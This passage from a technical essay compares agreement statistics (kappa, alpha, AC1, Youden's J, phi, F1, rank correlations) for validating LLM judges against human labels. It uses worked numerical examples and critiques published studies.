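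### Alpha as a measure of consistency

*Rating Roulette* applies alpha to a judge's agreement with itself. Three judges labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original article, and each did so three times with the same prompt and settings. They also repeated their verdicts on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Alpha on summaries | Alpha on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
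| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Qwen) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Correcting for chance is useful when a judge calls nearly every summary consistent. Such a judge will repeat most of its verdicts even if the few summaries it marks inconsistent are different in each run. Raw agreement between runs would then be high, but alpha would be near 0.

Turning off random sampling raises a judge's alpha between runs to 1, but it did not make Qwen3 a better judge. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.2% without sampling and 79.4% for a typical single run with sampling. Taking the majority verdict of three runs with sampling gave 80.6%, though these differences are all small.

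*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) shows that checking only an evaluator's consistency can miss a drop in its agreement with people. GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 5, five times each. With a detailed rubric and a reference answer in the prompt, its alpha across the five runs was 0.91, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.67 with human scores. Without the rubric and reference answer, alpha was still 0.90, but the correlation fell to 0.49.

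### Where the cut-offs come from

Two sets of cut-offs are commonly used to judge whether a kappa or alpha is high enough. Klaus Krippendorff suggested one in a 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of material such as newspapers and broadcasts. He advised researchers to rely on data with a coefficient of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when the coefficient is between 0.667 and 0.80.

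Landis and Koch published their scale for interpreting kappa in 1977, in a statistics paper that used the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis as its example. They called agreement slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

Neither set comes from an analysis of what errors cost, and neither takes account of label frequencies. Consider a judge that labels 90% of positive items and 90% of negative items correctly:

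| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | Substantial |
| 10% | 90% | 0.59 | Moderate |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | Slight |

The judge's accuracy on each class is the same in all three rows, but its kappa passes Krippendorff's stricter cut-off in the first row and misses even the looser one in the other two. Defenders of kappa can reply that the low value is deserved. At a prevalence of 1%, only one in twelve of the judge's positive verdicts is right, so anyone who acts on them will mostly be acting on false alarms. That is fair, but it means that "slight" describes the judge and the sample together, so it is a poor guide to how the judge would do on other samples.

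The same cut-off also corresponds to very different error rates, depending on the class balance. If the judge and the humans use the labels in the same proportions, the judge can reach a kappa of 0.80 with 10% of its verdicts wrong when the classes are balanced, but with only 0.4% wrong when one class makes up 1% of the items.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that statistics on observed scores can't separate the judge's behaviour from variation in the particular items it scored. It proposes a model borrowed from educational testing, which estimates a hidden quality for each response and, separately, how the judge turns quality into scores. The model addresses the right problem, but it requires more assumptions than a kappa and is harder to explain.

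The choice of coefficient can also matter near a cut-off. Artstein and Poesio cite work by Di Eugenio and Glass in which the same data fell above or below 0.67 depending on whether chance agreement was calculated from individual or pooled label frequencies. Sampling error is often a bigger problem. In the table of 100 items, the standard error of kappa is roughly √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) / 0.5, or 0.09. The 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.58, which covers nearly all of "fair" and "moderate".

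Even that calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that rubric verdicts usually aren't, because a judge that misreads a response once can get several criteria wrong. They recommend estimating the error by resampling whole responses with all their criteria.

### Comparing the judge's kappa with people's

As with raw agreement, the agreement between human raters on the same items is a better standard for a judge than a fixed cut-off, because the label frequencies are then similar on both sides of the comparison. On MT-Bench, for example, *Rating Roulette* reports an alpha of only 0.48 between human raters, so it would be unreasonable to reject a judge for falling short of 0.80.

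Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, built a test of this kind. They collected 1,994 answers to questions about documents and had three trained annotators score each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Then 54 models did the same task. A judge had to pass two steps:

1. Its scores had to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed.
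2. Its average kappa with the three annotators had to be no more than one standard deviation below the average kappa between annotators. Of the 36, 27 passed.

Correlation misses constant bias of the kind found in Tiwari's study, so Han and colleagues added the second step to catch it. In their hypothetical example, a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

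Such bias doesn't seem to have mattered much in this experiment, however. The 27 judges that passed the second step were the 27 with the highest correlations, all 0.826 or above, and the nine that failed were at 0.823 or below. Raising the first cut-off from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same judges without calculating kappa. The argument that correlation isn't enough is sound in principle, but these results don't provide an example of it.

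The second step is also less reliable than it looks. Three annotators form only three pairs, which is very few for calculating a standard deviation. And the published formula can't have produced the published scores. It compares every judge with the same human average and standard deviation, so judges with equal kappas should get equal scores. Yet GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.728, scored 1.55 standard deviations below the human average, while Llama 3.1 8B, with 0.730, scored 2.73 below. One judge passed with a kappa of 0.753 and another failed with 0.754. According to an appendix, the human figures change depending on which judge is in the group, which may explain the discrepancy.

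Four judges agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other, by over one standard deviation. Han and colleagues call these judges "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable than people or just miss the subtleties that people disagree about. The three-voter example from Zheng and colleagues showed that any judge that tends to give the majority answer will have this advantage, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

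### Random and systematic errors

No agreement coefficient, however high, shows that the remaining errors are harmless. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) used simulations to examine this for human labels that train and test machine learning systems. The systems could tolerate labels with low reliability as long as the disagreements looked like random noise. When the disagreements followed a pattern, the systems learned that pattern along with the real one, and their measured performance was better than their true performance. This could happen even with a coefficient of 0.80, the level many researchers treated as a guarantee.

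Judges raise a similar problem. Suppose two models each produce 1,000 responses, half of them acceptable. A judge makes 200 errors in total, rejecting 100 acceptable responses and accepting 100 unacceptable ones. Its raw agreement is 90%, and kappa, phi and alpha are all 0.80.

If the errors are spread evenly over the two models, the judge reports an acceptance rate of about 50% for each, which is correct. But if all the wrong rejections fall on the first model and all the wrong acceptances on the second, it reports 40% and 60%. The two-by-two table is the same in both cases, so every statistic calculated from it is the same. A developer can detect the difference only by making a separate table for each model.

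## Class imbalance and the case for error rates within each class

A judge that labels 90% of the items in each class correctly has a kappa that falls steeply as positives become rare. Other statistics react differently to the same change in prevalence:

| Statistic | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
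| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC₁ | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Phi | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

(Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, each of which treats a different class as the positive one.)

Raw agreement is constant in this table only because the judge is equally accurate on both classes. Judge A from the Meta example, with a sensitivity of 75.9% and a specificity of 85.5%, would have raw agreement of 81% on a balanced set and 85% on a set with 1% violations.

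Teams have little control over the prevalence in a validation set. Collot and colleagues explain that nobody knows the labels while the team is assembling the set, and that examples of rare behaviour are expensive to find. Throwing away common items to balance the classes would waste labels the team has already paid for. A statistic that depends on prevalence can therefore differ between two validation sets even with the same judge.

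### High agreement and low kappa

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) identified two paradoxes of kappa, and *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* (Hertzberg, Xu and Haber, 2006) restates them for two-by-two tables. First, at the same raw agreement, kappa can be much lower when one label makes up most of both raters' ratings than when they use both labels about equally. Second, again at the same raw agreement, kappa is higher when the raters lean towards opposite labels than when they both lean towards the same one.

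These invented tables of 100 items show both effects:

| Positive labels | Both positive | Only human positive | Only judge positive | Both negative | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 50, judge 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Human 10, judge 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Human 70, judge 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Human 60, judge 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 80% | 0.62 |

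Kappa drops from 0.80 to 0.44 partly because the judge in the second row is worse at detecting positive items. It finds only half of them, while the judge in the first row finds 90%. When positives are rare, a judge can miss many of them and still reach 90% agreement, so equal raw agreement doesn't mean the two judges are equally good. If the first judge kept its 90% sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 10%, its kappa would be 0.59. The change in prevalence therefore accounts for the drop from 0.80 to 0.59, and worse detection accounts for the rest.

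In the other paradox, the judge in the last row is clearly stricter than the human and still has the higher kappa. Most of the gain comes from the overall balance of the labels. If both raters had called 50 items positive and still agreed on 80%, kappa would have been 0.60. The mismatch in strictness makes this paradox seem more damaging than the first, but it adds less than 0.02 to kappa.

### Prevalence-adjusted kappa and AC₁

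The simplest repair is prevalence-adjusted kappa. It replaces the two counts of agreement with their average, does the same for the two counts of disagreement, and then calculates kappa as usual. Both raters now appear to use each label half the time, so expected agreement is always 0.5 and the result is

2 × raw agreement − 1.

With two labels, this is the same as Bennett's S. It doesn't fall when one class is rare, but it always ranks judges in the same order as raw agreement, so it has the same weakness.

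Kilem Gwet proposed AC₁ in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) as a more stable alternative to kappa and Scott's pi. AC₁ has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. For two labels, if q is the share of positive labels among all the labels from both raters, the formula is

p_e = 2q(1 − q).

As one label becomes rare, AC₁'s expected agreement falls, while kappa's rises. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC₁'s expected agreement cannot exceed 0.5, even if some raters label at random. Suppose two raters each call a random 10% of items positive. They will agree on 82% of items, but the formula puts expected agreement at only 18%, so AC₁ is 0.78 even though the labels contain no information.

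On the Meta data, AC₁ therefore fails in the same way as raw agreement:

| Statistic | Judge A | Judge B | Judge that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gwet's AC₁ | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |

AC₁ estimates chance agreement reasonably well when raters guess only on hard items, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but it is a poor way to choose a judge when one class is rare. Vach and Gerke (2023) make the general point in the title of their comparison, *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends AC₁ as less sensitive to prevalence, but warns against applying Landis and Koch's verbal scale to it, because its values aren't comparable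 with kappa's.

Hertzberg and colleagues object that many of the proposed companions to kappa treat chance arbitrarily, and they offer an index, λ_A, based on an explicit model. In the model, both raters label the easy items with certainty and agree. On each of the other items, at least one rater labels at random. λ_A estimates the share of easy items. Hertzberg and colleagues conclude that it is free of paradoxes, but this is hard to accept for the more important paradox. When both raters have the same positive rate, λ_A equals Scott's pi, which then equals kappa, so it also drops from 0.80 to 0.44 in the first two rows of the invented tables.

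### Should the statistic depend on prevalence?

Werner Vach had already defended kappa in a 2005 article whose title says that its dependence on prevalence "does not matter". The case for that view is that kappa describes how informative a set of verdicts is for a particular population. If most of a judge's positive verdicts are false alarms at a prevalence of 1%, its verdicts are worse evidence there than on a balanced set, even though its error rates are the same in both.

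*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* connects this dependence to bias in the odds ratio, which epidemiologists often use to compare two groups. The odds ratio is the odds of a condition in one group divided by the odds in the other. Classification errors that are equally common in both groups pull this ratio towards 1, and under some conditions kappa indicates how strongly.

The same thing happens with AI judges. Suppose long prompts produce violations 50% of the time and short prompts a third of the time, an odds ratio of 2. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity would report rates of 50% and 36.7%, which reduces the odds ratio to 1.73. If the true rates were 2% and 1%, the odds ratio would still be about 2, but the judge would report 11.6% and 10.8%, an odds ratio of only 1.08. The low kappa in the second case correctly reflects that almost none of the effect remains in the judge's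 results.

In percentage points, however, the judge preserves 80% of the true difference in both examples, reducing 16.7 points to 13.3 and 1 point to 0.8. Whether the team should use a statistic that varies with prevalence therefore depends partly on whether it cares about ratios or differences.

Some researchers choose kappa because they believe it doesn't have this dependence. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges of chatbot responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. The judges answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 responses, such as whether the response validated the user's delusion. Reese and colleagues expected mostly negative verdicts, and they preferred kappa to F1 because kappa "handles class imbalance in a robust manner".

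Kappa is robust in that it gives a score of 0 to a judge that always answers "no". But it varies widely with prevalence, and when positives are rare it nearly equals F1 (0.14 and 0.15 in the last column of the first table). This is because F1 ignores true negatives, and they hardly affect kappa once they greatly outnumber everything else.

This doesn't undermine the study's comparison of judges, because Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.75), Qwen (0.68) and Kimi K2 (0.56) graded the same responses against the same human labels. Comparing the seven questions is riskier. Kappa for single judges ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, and the panel of all three judges did worst on whether a response embellished the delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that this question is too abstract, which is plausible, but kappa alone can't distinguish a difficult question from one with few positive cases. A judge with 90% sensitivity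 and specificity would get a kappa of 0.80 on a question where half of the correct answers are "yes", but 0.43 where only 5% are (about 3 of the 64).

### Youden's J as the share of a difference that survives

The 80% that remained in the example above is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests. Collot and colleagues argue that it is the right statistic for choosing judges. Their argument starts from comparing violation rates between models.

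If a model's true violation rate is π, the judge correctly flags a share of its responses equal to sensitivity × π and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − π). The sum is the measured rate:

π̂ = (1 − specificity) + J × π.

This is a straight line whose intercept is the false positive rate, 1 − specificity, and whose slope is J. When the judge compares two models, the intercept cancels, so the measured difference is J times the true difference.

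Judge A reports a violation rate of 14.5% + 0.61π, where π is the true rate, and judge B reports 7.5% + 0.49π. If two models have true violation rates of 8% and 6%, A reports 19.4% and 18.2%, while B reports 11.5% and 10.5%. B's figures are closer to the true rates, but A preserves more of the 2-point difference between the models (1.2 points, against 1.0 for B).

J is 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 for a perfect judge. It is negative for a judge that flags a larger share of harmless responses than of violations. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, (J + 1) / 2, because people are used to a scale from 0 to 1. Balanced accuracy is 0.81 for A and 0.75 for B, and it always ranks judges in the same order as J.

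J is also closely related to kappa and phi. In terms of the two positive rates,

κ = J × 2π(1 − π) / [π(1 − π̂) + π̂(1 − π)].

If half of the items are positive, the fraction equals 1 and kappa equals J, whatever the judge's positive rate. Supporters of kappa and supporters of J therefore have nothing to dispute when the validation set is balanced.

Kappa is sometimes higher than J on an unbalanced set. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items, 10 of them positive, in which the judge finds 5 of the positives and raises no false alarms. Kappa is 0.64 and J is 0.50. When positives are rare, a few extra false alarms lower kappa a lot but barely affect J, while missed positives matter relatively more to J.

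### What is wrong with F1

Collot and colleagues want a statistic that doesn't change with prevalence, treats both classes equally, and gives the same result whichever class the team calls positive. F1 meets none of these criteria, because it leaves out true negatives and its precision component depends heavily on prevalence.

Suppose a judge passes every response in a set where 90% deserve to pass. Its F1 is 0.95, which looks excellent, if "pass" is the positive class, but 0 if "fail" is the positive class, while its J is 0 in both cases.

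Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, so it does not matter which class the team calls positive, but the average still depends on prevalence. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting the two scores separately. It calls them the proportions of specific agreement for positive and negative ratings, and describes them as the most informative summary for a doctor reading a two-by-two table. They are 0.45 and 0.91 for judge A, and 0.47 and 0.94 for judge B.

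Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately also avoids the dependence on prevalence. Collot and colleagues accept that the pair is sound, but want a single number because the two measures can favor different evaluators. A has the higher sensitivity and B the higher specificity, so a team would still have to decide how to combine the two measures.

J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which is itself a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. The Meta set has 83 violations and 917 harmless responses, so one missed violation lowers J as much as 11 false alarms. At a prevalence of 1%, one miss would lower J as much as 99 false alarms. Raw agreement always counts a miss and a false alarm the same. Compared with B, A raises four extra false alarms for every extra violation it finds, so a team that acts on individual verdicts should prefer A if one miss does more harm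 than four false alarms. No standard coefficient can determine the relative harm of the two errors, and Collot and colleagues say that safety teams may want to put very high sensitivity first.

### The evidence for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues support their argument with two real choices between judges and a simulation. The choice between A and B is the first case. In the other case, the judges checked whether responses followed a required format, and 200 of the 1,000 items were positive. Call these two judges E and F:

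| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge E | Judge F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 8.3% | 8.3% | 20% | 20% |
| True positives | 63 | 47 | 50 | 40 |
| False positives | 133 | 69 | 20 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | **0.90** | 0.83 | **0.84** |
| F1 | 0.45 | **0.47** | **0.37** | 0.33 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | **0.71** | **0.64** | 0.62 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | **0.42** | **0.30** | 0.29 |
| Youden's J | **0.61** | 0.49 | **0.225** | 0.200 |

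(The higher value in each pair is in bold. Collot and colleagues do not report kappa, which follows from the counts.)

They conclude that A and E are the better judges and that any statistic ranking the judges differently picks the wrong one. The cases show that the choice of statistic affects which judge is picked, but they can't show which statistic is right, because no one checked which judge ranked actual models more accurately. The only evidence that A beats B is that A has the higher J.

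The simulation ran 100,000 scenarios, each with five models, whose true violation rates were between 1% and 50%, and three judges with random sensitivity and specificity. Each judge graded a sample of responses from every model and ranked the models by their measured violation rates. The outcome was how many pairs of models a judge put in the right order, and the best judge was the one with the most. Separately, each statistic picked a judge using a labelled validation set.

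| Statistic used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Raw agreement | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The loss is the share of pairs that the best judge ordered correctly minus the share for the chosen judge. With raw agreement it was twice as large as with balanced accuracy, and with F1 almost three times. Raw agreement did worse still when positives were rare. Its loss more than doubled between validation sets with 30–70% positives and sets with 0.5–5%. (Collot and colleagues give the sample sizes as 800 validation items and 200 responses per model in the main text, but as 2,000 of each in the appendix.)

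This supports balanced accuracy over the three alternatives, though the simulated judges are strange. Their sensitivity and false positive rate were each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges had a negative J and tended to rank the models backwards. Much of the task was to avoid these judges, which raw agreement can fail to do. For example, at a prevalence of 10%, a judge that flags 20% of violations and 30% of harmless responses has a raw agreement of 65%. A judge that flags 90% of violations and 40% of harmless responses has a raw agreement of only 63%, although its J is 0.5 and the other judge's is −0.1.

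Choosing between two decent prompts is a different problem from avoiding backwards judges. Kappa and phi would also have avoided those judges, since they always have the same sign as J, but the simulation didn't include them.

### Adding sampling noise

The slope argument leaves out the noise in a measured rate. Accounting for this noise changes the ranking of the judges in the paper by Collot and colleagues, which does not include this step.

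Suppose two models have true rates that differ by a small amount Δ, and the judge grades n responses from each. The judge will measure a difference of about J × Δ. Each measured rate is a share of n yes-or-no verdicts, so the standard error of the difference is about √(2π̂(1 − π̂) / n). What matters for detecting the difference is the ratio of the two:

J × Δ / √(2π̂(1 − π̂) / n).

For a given pair of models and a given n, only J / √(π̂(1 − π̂)) varies from judge to judge. Phi can be written as

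φ = J × √(π(1 − π)) / √(π̂(1 − π̂)),

and π is also the same for every judge. The ability to detect a small difference is therefore proportional to phi, not to J.

With 2,000 responses per model, and differences of 2 points around a rate of 8.3% and 4 points around a rate of 20%, the figures are:

| Verdicts from | Measured difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Ratio | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
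| Humans, true difference 2 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 2.29 | 1 |
| Judge A | 1.23 | 1.26 | 0.98 | 0.427 |
| Judge B | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.423 |
| Humans, true difference 4 | 4.00 | 1.26 | 3.16 | 1 |
| Judge E | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.12 | 0.353 |
| Judge F | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.29 | 0.408 |

A and B are practically tied, since A would put the two models in the right order about 84% of the time and B 83%. A preserves more of the difference between the models, but the noise from its extra false alarms almost exactly cancels that advantage. A is clearly ahead on J (0.61 to 0.49) and B is ahead on kappa (0.42 to 0.38), so both statistics make the choice look more important than it is for this purpose.

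In the other case, the judge with the lower J, F, does better. It never raises a false alarm, and it would rank the two models correctly about 90% of the time, against 87% for E. A team that followed balanced accuracy would pick E, the slightly worse judge. Using raw agreement, the team would pick F, but it would also rank a judge that never flags anything ahead of B, so this case is weak support for raw agreement.

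One drawback of phi is that it depends on prevalence. The prevalence that matters is that of the models under comparison, which may differ from that of the validation set. Given their error rates, judges A and B are equally good at detecting small differences when the true violation rate is about 7%. A is better at higher rates and B at lower ones. A phi calculated on a validation set enriched with violations could therefore lead to choosing the wrong judge for a benchmark where violations are rare.

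The solution is to measure sensitivity and specificity on the validation set and insert them into the formula with the prevalence expected on the benchmark. This supports much of what Collot and colleagues say, since a team needs to carry the error rates within each class from one data set to another. But adding these rates with equal weight is not the best way to choose between judges when sampling noise is a concern. Similarly, for judges that return a score, Collot and colleagues advise setting the cut-off where J is highest, but the cut-off with the highest phi at the expected prevalence best separates similar models.

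(All of these comparisons also inherit the uncertainty in the error rates. With only 83 violations in the validation set, the gap in J between A and B is itself less than two standard errors, if their errors are independent.)

### When error rates differ between models

With enough responses, the noise disappears and any judge with a positive J will rank the models correctly, if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model. Collot and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that it can fail, because some judges favour their own outputs or those of related models.

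Even a small difference in a judge's false positive rate between two models can hide a real difference in their violation rates. Suppose again that the true violation rates differ by 2 points around 8.3%. Judge A measures a difference of 1.2 points if its false positive rate is 14.5% for both models, but none if that rate is about 1.3 points higher for the safer model. For judge B, a gap of 1.1 points would be enough, though this is a larger change relative to its usual false positive rate (14%, against 9% for A). Which judge is the better choice depends on whether such biases tend to be larger in judges that raise more false alarms.

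Sensitivity can also vary between models when the judge favours none of them. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant violations and 50% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 86% for a model whose violations are 80% blatant and 59% for a model whose violations are 80% subtle. Better safety training might well remove the blatant violations first, and the measured improvement would then be larger than the real one. The formulas for sensitivity and specificity don't depend on prevalence, but both values still depend on which positives and negatives are in the sample.

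### Correcting a measured rate

If the error rates are known, a team can also recover the true rate from the measured one. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. It solves the straight-line equation for π:

corrected rate = (π̂ + specificity − 1) / J.

Suppose judge A flags 17% of a new model's responses. The corrected violation rate is (0.170 + 0.855 − 1) / 0.614, or about 4.1%. The model with a measured rate of 19.6% had a true rate of 8.3%, so a measured gap of 2.6 points corresponds to a true gap of 4.2 points, and the new model has about half as many violations.

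*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI judges and points out that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. False positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 38% for judge A. A judge will therefore usually overestimate how often a rare behaviour occurs.

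The method was tested on simulated data with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 items with human labels. Confidence intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the point where false positives and false negatives cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The correction divides by J, so it also magnifies errors. A one-point error in the measured rate becomes a 1.6-point error in the corrected rate for judge A, and a 20-point error for a judge with a J of 0.05. At a J of 0, the judge flags the same share of responses whatever the true rate is, so the true rate can't be recovered. Lee and colleagues give a formula for roughly how many human labels it takes before the corrected rate is reliably less biased than the raw one. It gives about 3 labels when sensitivity and specificity are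 both 0.9, 110 when both are 0.55 and 2,550 when both are 0.51.

Corrected estimates can also fall below 0% or above 100%. If judge A flagged only 12% of a model's responses, the corrected rate would be −4%. That would mean the sample was unlucky or A's false positive rate was lower on this model's responses than on the validation set.

### How the correction compares with other methods

A simpler correction subtracts the judge's average error on the validation set. Prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few human labels with many machine predictions, uses this idea. On the Meta data, A's measured rate is 11.3 points too high, so the correction would subtract 11.3 points from every model's measured rate. But a model with a true violation rate of 30% would have a measured rate of 32.9%, which the correction would lower to 21.6%.

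Lee and colleagues show that this method is biased whenever the true rate differs between the validation set and the test set, while the Rogan–Gladen correction isn't. This is an important advantage for a team that grades many models with one validation set. However, the correction requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it can be noisier than the alternatives.

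Correcting every model with the same two error rates can't change their order, because it applies the same linear function to every measured rate. But Lee and colleagues report that their method improved the ranking of models on Chatbot Arena votes in cases where the judge's raw verdicts had distorted it. This is possible only if the estimated error rates differ between models, so fixing a wrong ranking requires human labels for each model.

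At that point, the team could instead estimate each model's rate from its human labels without using the judge. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses of a fixed number of labels, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of responses for free. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, using the judge can give a better estimate only when both are above about 0.85. Even at 0.9 each, it does so only for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

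When violations are rare, using human labels to estimate a model's violation rate directly is much more precise than using them to correct a judge's results. With 1,000 labels on the model's own responses and a true violation rate of 8.3%, the standard error is 0.9 points. If the team instead uses the 1,000 labels to measure judge A's error rates, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 1.9 points, no matter how many responses A then grades. Most of this comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because nearly all of the responses are harmless and a small error in the false positive rate affects every one of them. The judge's advantage is that one set of labels can serve for dozens of models, as long as the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

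## The case for comparing orderings

A team doesn't need to correct a judge's scores if it only uses them to rank responses. Some applications, for example, generate several answers to a prompt and show the user the one a judge scores highest. Adding 10 points to every score would not change which answer the user sees.

This argument for rank correlations is most persuasive for scores on a scale, because graders can use the same number to mean different things. Choi and colleagues describe two judges that score the same responses from 1 to 5. One uses all five levels, and the other uses only 3, 4 and 5. The second judge can never match a human score of 1 or 2, even if it always gives those responses its lowest score.

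### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

In this invented example, people score six responses from 1 to 6 and two judges score them from 0 to 100:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Judge G | 20 | 15 | 40 | 35 | 60 | 55 |
| Judge H | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 90 |

Pearson's r measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line. If x is the human score, y is the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

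r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

For judge G this is 152.5 / √(17.5 × 1,637.5), or 0.90.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. G's scores have the ranks 2, 1, 4, 3, 6 and 5, each one place away from the human rank. When there are no ties, ρ simplifies to 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank and n is the number of responses. For G, this gives 1 − 36/210, or 0.83.

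Kendall's τ looks at pairs of responses. A pair is concordant if the judge and people put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2).

Six responses make 15 pairs, and G reverses three of them, so τ is (12 − 3) / 15, or 0.60. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2, which is 80% here.

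| Coefficient | Judge G | Judge H |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Spearman | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Kendall | 0.60 | 1.00 |

(G's 0.90 and 0.60 describe the same scores, so a Pearson from one paper is not comparable with a Kendall from another.)

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) use the same kind of contrast in *Ties Matter*. Pearson is higher for a noisy evaluator whose scores rise roughly linearly with the human scores, while Kendall is higher for one whose scores match the human order perfectly but rise nonlinearly. Spearman is a compromise, closer to Pearson for the noisy evaluator and to Kendall for the perfectly ordered one.

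Which judge is better depends on how the scores will be used. H is better for picking the best response, since it orders every pair correctly. But averaging H's scores can give badly wrong results. Suppose one model produces a response as bad as response 1 and another as good as response 6, while a second model produces two as good as response 5. People's scores average 3.5 for the first model and 5 for the second. G's averages of 37.5 and 60 also put the second model ahead, but H's averages of 45.5 and 10 put the first ahead. A perfect τ on single responses therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge's averages will put two models in the right order.

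Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting both Pearson and Kendall when both the order and a linear relationship matter. They warn that a single extreme point can dominate Pearson. When they added to their noisy example one very high score on which the evaluator and the humans agreed, Pearson was 0.99 and Kendall was 0.82.

### What an ordering leaves out

If people score four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, all three correlations are 1. Exact agreement is 0. Random scores with the same frequencies would match 3/16 of the time, so Cohen's kappa is (0 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875), or −0.23. (Weighted kappa with squared penalties is 0.71.)

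This insensitivity to a constant shift is harmless when a team is choosing the best of several responses, or comparing two models with the same judge, because the shift cancels. It is a problem when the score itself has a meaning. With a pass mark of 4, people would pass one of the four responses and the judge would pass two. A shift also matters if a team replaces its judge during a project and compares new scores with old ones, since the apparent progress could come entirely from a more lenient judge.

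Defenders of correlation can reply that a shift is easy to repair. If the order is perfect and there are no ties, then for any human pass mark, some cut-off on the judge's scale will give the same passes and fails on the validation set. In the example, that cut-off is 5 instead of 4. A rank correlation therefore measures how good the judge could be after recalibration. But somebody has to recalibrate the judge, and the new cut-off will work only as long as the shift stays the same on new material.

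Choi and colleagues measure the spread and the shift separately. They use their model's quality estimates to calculate the gap between a grader's top-scoring and bottom-scoring responses, then divide the judge's gap by the human gap. They also measure the distance between the two distributions of quality. A ratio near 1 with a large distance indicates that the judge separates good responses from bad about as widely as people do but is systematically more lenient or strict, a difference no correlation could reveal.

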